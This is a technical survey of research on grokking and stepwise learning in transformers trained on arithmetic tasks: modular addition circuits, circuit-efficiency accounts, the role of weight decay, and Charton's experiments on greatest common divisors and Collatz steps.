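Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained network does modular addition. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113, about 3,830 pairs, and used all of them at every step. The network represents numbers as angles and adds the angles:

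1. The embedding layer turns the number $a$ into the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$ (the frequency), and stores the angle's cosine and sine. It does the same for $b$.
2. The attention layer and the small network after it combine these values using the identities
$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$
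3. The output layer gives every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The score is highest, at 1, when $c$ is the right answer.

Going all the way round the circle changes nothing, so the network does not need a separate step to subtract 113. With modulus 7 and $k=1$, each number is a turn of about 51°. For 5 + 4, the angles 257° and 206° add up to 463°, which is the same as 103°, the angle for 2. The possible answers get these scores:

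| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At $k=35$ the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores puts it far below the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. Four others, trained from different random seeds, used three or four each, and the frequencies differed between networks.

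*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) offers an explanation for this variation, based on simpler two-layer networks without attention. Several frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the one that starts strongest and best aligned grows fastest. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequencies the network ends up using.

Nanda and colleagues also tested the network by deleting parts of its calculation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network adds angles. Periodic patterns alone would not be enough to show this, because *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found strong ones in networks whose number embeddings did not let a simple classifier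 tell odd numbers from even ones.

### Gradual progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies in the final network, they looked for them in earlier copies using two measures. For restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the output, which shows how well the unfinished circuit works by itself. For excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs, which shows how much it still relies on memorised answers.

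| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 steps, the network was building the circuit while its loss on training and test pairs hardly changed. Test performance jumped only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removed the memorised solution that had been interfering with answers to unseen pairs.

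The test loss, a continuous score, also drops abruptly, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth improvement by re-scoring answers, but here it appears only when researchers look inside the network. Even then the improvement is not perfectly steady, because the restricted loss curve bends at about the time the jump begins.

These measures are of limited use for prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers usually derive them from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries all 56 possible frequencies, so the final ones need not be known in advance. But this version still assumes that the network will solve the task with angles, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come.

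### More data and unlimited data

Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus and the share of pairs used for training.

| Modulus | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% (about 840) | No generalisation at the usual weight decay; delayed at five times that strength |
| 113 | 10% or 20% (about 1,300 or 2,600) | No generalisation within 40,000 steps |
| 113 | 30% to 50% (about 3,800 to 6,400) | Delayed |
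| 113 | 60% or more (at least 7,700) | Immediate |
| 401 | 5% or 10% (about 8,000 or 16,000) | No generalisation |
| 401 | 20% or 30% (about 32,000 or 48,000) | Immediate |

Neither the number of examples nor their share of the table explains these results on its own. Modulus 401 needed more than 16,000 examples, but 4,000 were enough for modulus 113. A 20% share gave immediate success with modulus 401 and none with modulus 113.

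To see what happens with practically unlimited data, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary addition of five-digit numbers, drawing new random sums for every batch. There are ten billion possible pairs, so the model almost never saw the same sum twice. Its loss was the same on training and test sums throughout, so generalisation was not delayed. The loss still fell in sharp drops, one for each of the six digits of the answer, though one drop was not visible in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of another.

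When the model trained on a fixed set of 700 sums instead, its training loss fell first and its test loss followed much later. The same contrast appeared on two other tasks, continuing a repeated sequence and picking out a special token. In these experiments, limited data therefore caused the delay but not the abruptness, which also occurred with fresh data.

### A competition between two solutions

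Why should a network that already answers its training problems perfectly change its method? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that two circuits compete. One memorises the training pairs and the other computes the answer by a general rule. Both fit the training set, but training also penalises large weights:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{cross-entropy loss} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

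where $\lVert\theta\rVert$, the weight norm, is the overall size of the weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay. Even at 100% accuracy, a network can lower its cross-entropy loss by giving the right answers higher scores. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network will memorise first, then gradually strengthen the general circuit and weaken the memorising one. In a simplified simulation, the delay disappeared when both circuits learned at the same speed. When the general circuit was the less efficient one, it never took over.

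On this account, memorising another pair takes more weight, while the general rule covers it without any extra. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Training should eventually favour the general rule above that size and memorisation well below it. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on one-layer transformers, mainly with addition modulo 113.

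The first concerns efficiency itself. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, which follow no rule. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit did not.

Varma and colleagues make two predictions about what they call ungrokking. They trained a network on the full table until it was perfect, then continued training it on a small part of the same table. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from very high to almost zero. This threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Most other work on forgetting adds new training data, but this network lost its skill even though they had only removed examples.

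The fourth prediction is that a network near the critical size might settle on a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with partial success long after fitting their training sets, including one that reached 83% accuracy. This evidence is weaker because the theory allows such mixtures but doesn't require them, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these networks would have reached perfect accuracy with more training.

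Ungrokking is the most convincing result, and it shows that this threshold differs from the one in table completion. A table with too few known entries leaves the missing ones undetermined, whereas the network in the ungrokking experiment already had the right circuit and lost it because memorising a small training set requires smaller weights.

The 200 networks also show that some of the networks that failed in the earlier table may only have needed more training. Varma and colleagues estimate the critical size for modulus 113 at somewhat below 1,500 pairs. Nanda and colleagues saw no success with about 2,600 pairs, but they stopped after 40,000 steps. Some of the 200 networks stayed at partial accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully.

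### Grokking without weight decay

The account's main weakness is that it depends on weight decay, which the best-known example of grokking, Power and colleagues' division run, did not use. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that training without weight decay may also favour efficient circuits, though less strongly.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why weight decay often seems necessary. Once a network gets every training pair right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, which changes none of its answers. Eventually the right answer's score is so far ahead that the computer rounds the loss to exactly zero. (In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number far below one ten-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged.) The training signal for the right answer then vanishes and learning stops, sometimes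 before the network makes any progress on unseen pairs.

They tested this by replacing the function that turns scores into probabilities with one that grows more slowly. Networks trained on 40% of the sums modulo 113 then generalised after a delay without weight decay, even as their weights grew substantially. A second change removed the part of each update that only scales up the scores, and the networks generalised quickly, without first overfitting. Rounding errors may therefore explain, at least partly, why Nanda and colleagues' networks failed to generalise without weight decay. Weight decay still helps in this account, because it keeps the scores from growing without limit.

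Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay by changing the input. In the usual set-up, each number has its own input unit, which makes pairs easy to memorise. When they instead gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, accuracy on training and test pairs rose together. The sums and the rule were unchanged, so whether addition modulo 113 shows grokking depends partly on how the numbers are encoded.

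Researchers still disagree about the role of the weight norm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the norm. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that runs on modular addition and subtraction grokked even though the norm kept rising, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) concludes from several such results that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) still argues that the norm causally controls the length of the delay. These positions are compatible if large weights can slow generalisation but other factors can too.

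*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes a formula in which the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the norms of the memorised and the general solution. Multiplication modulo 97 had a delay about 3.5 times as long as addition, and its memorising networks had larger norms, as the formula requires. But the formula does not explain why those norms differ. Power and colleagues had pointed out that multiplication modulo 97 without zero is the same task as addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. Zero appears in only 2% of the pairs, so one would expect the two tasks to be about equally hard.

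*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that the delay shrank greatly or disappeared in networks designed to match the symmetries of modular addition and have less freedom to memorise. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), whether a model with 11,856 weights grokked sums modulo 10 was sensitive to small differences in how the computer carried out its calculations, so the researchers had to keep the device and the number of processor threads constant.

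Varma and colleagues' account still explains ungrokking well, and none of these results undermines their finding that memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows. But the account is incomplete as a general explanation of the delay, because networks can also grok without weight decay and while their weights grow.

### Three-digit and nine-digit sums

Ordinary addition can also show this delay. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million weights from scratch on two kinds of sums, with two random seeds for each set-up.

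| | Three-digit sums | Nine-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers added | 0 to 999, with a total of at most 999 | 1 to 9 digits, with the lengths balanced |
| Tokens per number | 1 | Up to 3, each covering three digits |
| Possible pairs | About 500,000 | About $10^{18}$ |
| Training text | 3 billion tokens, about 1,000 passes through the pairs | 3 billion tokens, a few hundred million sums |
| Result | Delayed success with one seed, failure with the other | Smooth improvement on training and test sums together |

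The table's results for three-digit sums come from training with AdamW, the optimiser that Nanda and colleagues also used. With the first seed, the model fitted its training set and then improved sharply on test sums after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, or roughly 500 to 700 passes through the data. With the second seed, the model never fully fitted its training set, so that run failed to train rather than memorising without generalising. Two seeds are too few to estimate how often either outcome occurs.

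A simple explanation for the contrast is the number of possible problems. A model that sees the same half a million sums a thousand times can lower its loss by memorising them. With nine-digit numbers, memorising a sum is almost useless, because that sum will probably never come up again. Very short sums do recur, but they make up a small part of the data. The model therefore lowers its training loss mostly by learning methods that also work on new sums, so accuracy on training sums and accuracy on new sums rise together.

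The best support for this explanation is Nanda and colleagues' experiment with five-digit sums, where training on 700 fixed sums produced a delay and training on fresh ones did not. But repetition isn't sufficient to cause a delay, because their models trained repeatedly on the same 48,000 pairs, 30% of the sums modulo 401, still generalised immediately.

Fu and colleagues emphasise the way numbers are split into tokens. In a nine-digit sum, each answer token is the sum of two three-digit blocks, plus any carry, modulo 1,000, so the model has to solve a modular problem for every block. In the three-digit task, the total never exceeds 999, so the sums never wrap around and nothing in the data favours representing numbers as angles. In a separate test on six-digit sums, models developed the expected periodic representations when numbers were split into three-digit blocks, but not when most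 numbers were single tokens. The number of possible sums was the same in both cases, so repetition can't explain the difference. However, the test didn't examine whether success on new sums came late.

Weight decay probably did not cause the late jump in the three-digit run. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, it shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step. If Fu and colleagues used the same optimiser settings for addition as for their text-trained models, weight decay would have shrunk the weights by less than 2% over the whole run.

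The two tasks differ in both repetition and tokenisation, so comparing them can't show which one caused the delay. Training the nine-digit model on a fixed set of 500,000 sums would test this directly. If repetition is the cause, success on new sums should come late, even though each number is still split into blocks.

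## Greatest common divisors and Collatz steps

Grokking requires a training set small enough to memorise, but sudden jumps in accuracy also occur when a model is almost never trained on the same problem twice. The mathematician François Charton has studied two such tasks: finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and a calculation from the Collatz problem. In both, accuracy rises in a series of jumps, and we know which problems the model has just learned to solve at each one, so we can check whether models learn common problems before rare ones, as they would if frequency in the training data determined the order.

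### Three rules that predict the answers

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 8 and 12 is 4. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained transformers with about 34 million weights on random pairs of numbers up to a million. An encoder reads the pair, and a decoder writes the GCD. Each "epoch" is 300,000 newly drawn pairs, so training time and the number of distinct examples grow together, and these runs can't separate their effects.

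Large GCDs are rare. The probability that two random numbers have GCD $k$ is about $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, which is 61% for 1, 15% for 2 and 0.006% for 100. Charton therefore measures both accuracy on random pairs and how many of the GCDs from 1 to 100 the model gets right, using about 1,000 test pairs for each GCD.

The models read and write numbers as digits in a chosen base. In base 10, 160 has the digits 1, 6 and 0. In base 30 it has the digits 5 and 10, because 160 = 5×30 + 10. With base 10, the model reached an accuracy of 84.7%, but it got only 13 of the 100 GCDs right. (The introductory example in *Int2Int* (2025), a code library for such experiments, gives almost the same accuracy, 84.6%.) Three rules predict nearly all its answers, right and wrong:

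1. The model gives the same answer to almost all pairs that have the same GCD.
2. The GCDs it gets right are products of primes that divide the base. In base 2 they are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. In base 10 they are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, multiplied by 1, 5 or 25.
3. For any other GCD, the model answers with the largest number on its list that divides it.

| True GCD | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
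|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in base 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Answer in base 10 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 8 | 25 | 10 |

A model can follow these rules using the last digits. In binary, 8 is 1000 and 12 is 1100. They end in three and two zeros, so both are divisible by $2^2 = 4$, which is their greatest common divisor. For 7 and 14, which are 111 and 1110, the same method gives 1 instead of 7. In base 10, a number is divisible by 25 if it ends in 00, 25, 50 or 75, but its last digits don't determine whether it is divisible by 3 or 7.

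Accuracy on random pairs makes these models look better than they are. A base-2 model that follows the rules perfectly gets only the powers of two right, yet its accuracy is

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(1+\frac14+\frac1{16}+\dots\right)\approx 81\%.$$

The base had a large effect on both scores. Base 420, which has many small divisors, gave 96.8% accuracy and 38 correct GCDs, while base 31 gave 61.3% accuracy and only 2 correct GCDs. Model size had almost no effect. In base 30, a one-layer model with fewer than 300,000 weights reached 93.3% accuracy, and a 24-layer model with 714 million weights reached 93.4%. The ability to find a particular GCD can therefore appear suddenly during training even if increasing model size does not produce it.

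### The jumps in base 30 and base 1000

In base 30, the model soon learned to predict 17 GCDs, the products of 1, 2 or 4 with 1, 3 or 9 and with 1 or 5. It learned the rest in three jumps.

| Epoch (approximate) | New factor | GCDs gained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 25, 50, 75, 100 | 21 |
| 220 | 8 | 8, 24, 40, 72 | 25 |
| 660 | 27 | 27, 54 | 27 |

These jumps barely change accuracy on random pairs, because the ten new GCDs together make up about 1.3% of such pairs. The model had already reached 90% accuracy after two epochs.

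The transformer didn't learn divisors in order of frequency. It learned 25 at about epoch 50 and 8 at about epoch 220, even though 8 divides both numbers in one random pair out of 64, and 25 in only one out of 625. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes two simple models of how a network acquires skills, and both predict the opposite order. In one, the network learns skills strictly one after another, starting with the most frequent. In the other, it learns each skill independently, in a time inversely proportional to its frequency.

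The number of digits each test needs may explain the order in which the model learned these factors. Since 25 divides 30² = 900, the last two base-30 digits show whether a number is divisible by 25. Neither 8 nor 27 divides 900, but both divide 30³, so those tests need three digits. Among the factors that need two digits, the model learned 4 and 9 before the rarer 25, and among those that need three, it learned 8 before the rarer 27. So frequency may well have affected the order, but needing an extra digit mattered more than a tenfold difference in frequency.

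In one run with base 1000, the model eventually learned GCD 3, which shares no factor with the base. After 84 epochs, it had learned the same 13 GCDs as in base 10, which has the same prime factors. The training loss then stayed flat for about 100 epochs. Accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 rose from 0.2% at epoch 188 to 93% at epoch 193, and the model trained on only about 100,000 such pairs in between. By epoch 220, it had also learned the products of 3 and its earlier GCDs, for a total of 22.

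Divisibility by 3 is harder in base 1000 because it depends on all the digits. Since 1000 is one more than a multiple of 3, a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Numbers below a million have at most two digits in this base, so the model has to add two digits modulo 3. Knowing only one of those digits doesn't help, just as the units digit of one addend alone doesn't help a model predict the units digit of a sum.

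All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because the answer 3 is a single token in base 1000, and the training loss also drops suddenly at such jumps. Five epochs are roughly 6,000 training steps, and about 220,000 steps came before them. This is a loss plateau, which Charton calls grokking, though he points out that the usual pattern of grokking can't occur here because the model never trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples that it could overfit.

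Chance also affects the order in which a model learns GCDs. In base 2401, the sum of a number's digits shows whether it is divisible by 2 or by 3. Two runs drew their examples from the same distribution, but one learned GCD 2 at epoch 39 and GCD 3 at epoch 346, while the other learned GCD 3 at epoch 117 and GCD 2 at epoch 399.

### Changing the mix of examples

Charton made the jumps in base 30 come earlier by changing 5% of the training examples so that every GCD was equally common among them. The other 95% were ordinary random pairs. The model then predicted 25 GCDs correctly after 30 epochs instead of 250, and 27 after 175 instead of 660.

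This speed-up is larger than one would expect from the change in frequency. Pairs with a GCD of exactly 8 make up about 0.95% of the examples with or without the addition. Pairs in which 8 divides both numbers rise only from 1.6% to 2.1%. The rarest multiples gain more, and a GCD of 72 becomes about five times as common. But the model reached 25 GCDs about eight times as fast, and in the original run it had to learn the factor 8 to get that far.

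The same addition did not raise the number of correct GCDs in any of the 17 large bases Charton tried. In base 1000, the best model got 15 GCDs right with it and 22 without it, and in base 2025 it got 18 right instead of 28. A training mix that helps in one base can therefore be useless or harmful in another.

Changing the size of the numbers had a larger and more consistent effect. If the numbers are drawn uniformly up to a million, 90% of them are above 100,000, and a pair such as 6 and 9 almost never appears. Charton instead used log-uniform sampling, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. Both numbers are then below 10 in 3% of pairs, and below 100 in 11%. The test pairs were still drawn uniformly, yet in base 10 the number of correct GCDs rose from 13 to 48. The model learned the GCDs 1, 2, 4 and 5 by epoch 3, and 3 and 8 by epoch 25. It learned 7 and 9 by about epoch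 220, and 11 by about epoch 750.

According to Charton, this sampling doesn't change how common each GCD is, so the gain can't come from extra examples of rare GCDs. He suggests that the model memorises small cases, as children memorise multiplication tables, and that this helps it with larger ones.

Log-uniform sampling also made the jumps less sharp. Each jump took several epochs, during which the model's answers were split between the old value and the new one, such as 7 and 49. This is evidence that the training data can affect how suddenly a model learns something, as well as whether and when.

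Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, found a similar benefit when training models to compute the remainder when $a^b$ is divided by $c$, with $a$ and $b$ up to a million and $c$ up to 100. Log-uniform sampling of $a$ and $b$ raised test accuracy from 13% to 80%. They attribute the gain to a better balance among the answers, but making the answers equally common while keeping $a$ and $b$ uniform raised accuracy only to 28%, so the small numbers themselves probably matter more. The model also learned related cases together. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, its accuracy rose from about 20% to 100% for $c$ = 23, 46, 69 and 92, all multiples of 23. They report a single random seed, so we don't know how much these results vary.

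The best GCD results that still followed Charton's rules came from training on numbers and GCDs that were both roughly log-uniform. The models using bases above 1000 then all got between 87 and 91 GCDs right. But in base 2, accuracy on random pairs fell to 16.5% because the model failed to learn GCD 1, which made up only 19% of its training examples instead of 61%.

When Charton made all GCDs equally common in the training data, accuracy swung wildly. A base-10 model scored 81% at epoch 266, 6% at epoch 267 and 4% at epoch 268. It still sorted pairs into the same groups as before, such as the group whose GCDs share no factor with 10, and gave one answer for each group. With ordinary data, the answer for that group is 1, its most common GCD. With balanced data, no GCD in the group is more common than the others, and the model's answer changed from 1 to 19 to 73 over the three epochs. Most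 random pairs have GCD 1, so accuracy collapsed when the answer changed from 1. The number of correct GCDs stayed fairly stable from one epoch to the next and rose in steps from 10 to 17 over the whole run.

(The same GCD task also appears in *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024), which tests the effect of repeating part of the training data.)

### Long Collatz steps

A Collatz sequence starts with any positive whole number. If the number is even, divide it by two. If it is odd, replace $n$ with $(3n+1)/2$. A famous conjecture holds that the sequence always reaches 1. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained models on a function that combines several of these steps, which they call a long Collatz step. It starts with an odd number:

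1. Apply $(3n+1)/2$ until the result is even. Call the number of repetitions $k$.
2. Halve the result until it is odd. Call the number of halvings $k'$.

Starting from 9, the first stage gives 14 and the second gives 7. Starting from 11, the first stage takes two repetitions:

| Start | First stage | Second stage | $k$ | $k'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 17, 26 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
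| 13 | 20 | 10, 5 | 1 | 2 |

If $k$ and $k'$ are known, a single formula gives the answer:

$$\kappa(n)=\frac{(3/2)^k(n+1)-1}{2^{k'}}.$$

For 11, this is (2.25 × 12 − 1)/2 = 13.

Charton and Narayanan trained one model for each base from 2 to 57, using about 300 million random odd numbers below $10^{12}$. The best models, in bases 24, 16 and 32, reached 99.7% exact-match accuracy. The base 11 model reached 37%, and the base 3 model only 25%.

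During training, the models' accuracy jumped between the same levels in every base: about 25%, 37%, 55%, 71%, 81%, 88% and 92%. Models using odd bases usually stopped at one of the lower levels, while those using even bases climbed further. In the GCD task, by contrast, the levels depended on the base.

Charton and Narayanan found the reason by sorting the test numbers by their remainders after division by powers of two. The base-11 model got more than 96% right among numbers with remainder 1, 9 or 11 after division by 16, and less than 1% right in every other group. In binary, these are the numbers that end in 001 or 1011. Of all whole numbers, 1/8 end in 001 and 1/16 end in 1011. Since the test contains only odd numbers, these shares double, which gives the model's accuracy:

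$$2\left(\frac18+\frac1{16}\right)=37.5\%.$$

The binary ending matters because it determines $k$ and $k'$. The number of 1s at the end is $k$. For example, if $n$ ends in 01, then $n=4m+1$ and $k=1$. The first stage gives $6m+2$, and one halving gives $3m+1$, which is odd exactly when $m$ is even. So among these numbers, $k'=1$ exactly when $n$ ends in 001. Charton and Narayanan prove that, in general, the last $k+k'+1$ binary digits determine the two loop lengths.

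| Accuracy level | New pair $(k,k')$ | Binary ending | Share of odd numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | (1,1) | 001 | 25% | 9 gives 7 |
| 37% | (2,1) | 1011 | 12.5% | 11 gives 13 |
| 55% | (1,2) | 1101 | 12.5% | 13 gives 5 |
| 55% | (3,1) | 00111 | 6.25% | 7 gives 13 |
| 71% | (1,3) | 00101 | 6.25% | 5 gives 1 |
| 71% | (2,2) | 10011 | 6.25% | 19 gives 11 |
| 71% | (4,1) | 101111 | 3.1% | 47 gives 121 |

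### What the wrong answers show about the jumps

Most wrong answers come from the right formula with loop lengths that are too short. When a number needs more halvings than an odd-base model has learned, the model usually stops early. For 13, stopping after one halving gives 10 instead of 5. Exact match gives no credit for such an answer, so one might suspect that a more lenient score would turn the jumps into gradual progress. Charton and Narayanan's error counts show what happens if we also accept answers that are too large by a factor of exactly 2, 4, 8 and so on:

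| Base | Exactly right | Right, or off by a power of two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.8% | 49.7% |
| 11 | 37.3% | 74.5% |
| 19 | 55.9% | 86.8% |
| 27 | 71.4% | 93.0% |

The lenient scores are much higher, but they still form distinct levels close to 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%, the shares of odd numbers with $k$ up to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Models that Charton and Narayanan trained on the first stage alone rose through these levels in jumps. The choice of score affects the height of each jump, but the models still learn one loop length after another.

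When a number's $k$ is larger than any the model has learned, most errors again fit the formula, with the largest learned $k$ and $k'=1$. The models therefore have more trouble working out how many times to repeat each stage than doing the arithmetic.

That also explains why the base matters so much. A base-32 digit encodes five binary digits, so the last digit gives a model the binary ending directly. In base 11, the remainder after division by 16 depends on every digit of the number. Charton and Narayanan find it mysterious that odd-base models learn binary endings at all, because the models they trained to convert numbers between bases almost always failed. But fully converting a number near $10^{12}$ requires 40 binary digits, while a base-11 model at the 37% level needs only the last two to treat the first two classes correctly, so the failed conversions don't show that this smaller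 task is too hard.

The answers in the training data matter too. When Charton and Narayanan trained models to output only $k$ and $k'$, without doing any arithmetic, the odd-base models always answered (1,1) and stayed at 25% accuracy. They never learned to separate the longer endings, even though the task looks easier and the input was of the same kind. Charton and Narayanan suggest that the models get stuck on (1,1) because at least one of its two numbers is right in 75% of cases, so training does little to change the answer. The full long Collatz step has no such easy guess.

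### Can frequency alone explain the order?

The classes that the Collatz models learn first are also the most common. A class with loop lengths $k$ and $k'$ makes up $2^{-(k+k')}$ of all odd numbers, so each additional loop repetition halves the class's frequency and adds one binary digit to the ending that defines it. When numbers are drawn uniformly, rarer classes therefore always have longer endings, and the models could learn the common classes first either because they are common or because their endings are short.

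But the order doesn't match frequency exactly. The classes (2,1) and (1,2) each make up 12.5% of odd numbers, yet models learn (2,1) first in every base. The class (3,1) is half as common as (1,2), but models learn both in the same jump. They also learn (4,1) together with (1,3) and (2,2), which are each twice as common.

Charton and Narayanan's description of the learning process accounts for these exceptions. The models learn to distinguish one more binary digit at a time, starting from the right, and treat each ending as the shortest loops compatible with it:

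| Binary digits distinguished | How the model treats each ending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 as (1,1) | 25% |
| 2 | 01 as (1,1), 11 as (2,1) | 37.5% |
| 3 | 001 as (1,1), 101 as (1,2), 011 as (2,1), 111 as (3,1) | 56.25% |

The model needs only two digits to tell 11 from 01 and get (2,1) right. It needs a third to tell (1,2) from (1,1). That third digit also separates 111 from 011, so the model gets (3,1) right at the same time, even though (3,1) is rarer. Frequency alone doesn't predict this pattern, but the table doesn't rule out that frequency affects how long each jump takes to arrive.

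Charton and Narayanan also tested the effect of frequency directly by changing the training data. They drew $k$ from 1 to 16, either with equal probability or with probability proportional to $1/k$, and left the distribution of $k'$ unchanged. They still sampled the test numbers uniformly. If long first stages were hard only because they were rare, this change should have made them easier to learn.

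| Base | Usual data | $k$ uniform | $k$ log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 54 | 90.3% | 89.6% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 89.5% | 49.3% | 87.2% |
| 27 | 71.8% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 11 | 37.3% | 0% | 0% |

With log-uniform $k$, accuracy rose by a few points in some even bases and fell in others. With uniform $k$, it fell in more of them. Accuracy in all the odd bases dropped to nearly zero. Rebalancing did not bring the large gains seen in the GCD experiments, which suggests that the problem's structure limits these models more than the rarity of long loops does.

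The data still matters, because the new mix prevented odd-base models from learning even the first class, (1,1). Scarcity can't be the reason, since with log-uniform $k$ this class still makes up about 15% of the examples. That is more than (2,1) does in the usual data, from which almost every odd-base model learned (2,1). One possible reason is that numbers with $k$ above 4 rise from 6% to 38% of the examples, so a simple first approximation may no longer give the model a useful signal. Charton and Narayanan conclude that odd-base models may need the natural distribution for the learning pattern to emerge.

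The paper reports only final accuracies for the rebalanced data, not the order in which the models learned the classes. With uniform $k$, the classes (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) and so on are equally common. If even-base models still learned them in that order, frequency could not be the cause. In the talk *Mathematical Discovery*, Charton lists the relation between the learning pattern and the data distribution as an open question.

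A different arithmetic task comes closer to that test. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* trained a transformer on expressions that combine additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23. In its first dataset, all lengths from 1 to 10 were equally common. The model still learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last, and the loss on individual answers fell in short, sharp drops. The order was the same when short expressions were much more common than long ones. Short expressions therefore do not have to be more common overall for the model to learn them first. However, there are far fewer distinct short expressions, so the model may have seen each of them more often. The distribution of lengths did affect the total loss, which fell almost in a straight line when all lengths were equally common.

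*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified model of learning. In that model, a network can learn a frequent task after a rarer one if the frequent task is more complex. Similarly, the base-30 model learned the rarer 25 before the more frequent 8.

### When a model needs the hard examples

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado, 2026) studied a single Collatz step, which gives $n/2$ for an even number and $3n+1$ for an odd one. The numbers went up to 10,000, mostly in base 8. The model's accuracy jumped at around training step 44,000, but by step 2,000 a simple classifier could already tell from the encoder's internal values whether the input was even or odd, with 99.7% accuracy.

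The encoder was therefore ready long before the answers improved. When Gomezjurado gave a new model a fully trained encoder, the model reached 70% accuracy 2.75 times as fast as one trained from scratch. A fully trained decoder didn't help a new encoder at all. Most of the delay came from the decoder learning to use information that the encoder already provided.

Base 2 failed completely in this experiment but reached about 98% in Charton and Narayanan's. Gomezjurado's base-2 model briefly memorised its training numbers and then collapsed. The two experiments used different tasks, but they also differed in how much data was available. Gomezjurado drew from at most 10,000 numbers, while Charton and Narayanan drew from 500 billion. How well a base works may therefore depend on the amount of data.

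Gomezjurado also varied how often the training data contained long carry chains, which make $3n+1$ hard to compute. When the data had no odd numbers with carries longer than two positions, accuracy on odd numbers never rose above 38.3%. When long carry chains were more common than usual, accuracy on odd numbers was 91.5%, the same as with the usual data, but accuracy on even numbers, which the model has to halve, fell to 26.9%.

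## Flat loss, sudden drops and repeated examples

Charton's base-1000 model learned to recognise GCD 3 suddenly after a long loss plateau, although neither the data distribution nor the training procedure had changed. This can happen when two parts of a network depend on each other, so that neither can improve much until the other has. A small mathematical model shows how this produces a plateau and how the training data changes its length.

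### One relevant token among many

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which the input is $T$ tokens, each a random vector of $d$ numbers. The correct answer is $W^*x_T$, the last token multiplied by a fixed matrix. The model averages the tokens, weighted by the attention each receives, and multiplies the result by its own matrix $W$. It has to learn both to attend only to the last token and to make $W$ match $W^*$.

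Training starts with $W$ at zero and attention spread evenly. With $T=512$, the relevant token makes up 0.2% of the average, so $W$ gets only a weak signal. Attention gets no signal at first, because while $W$ is zero, the output is zero whatever the attention weights are.

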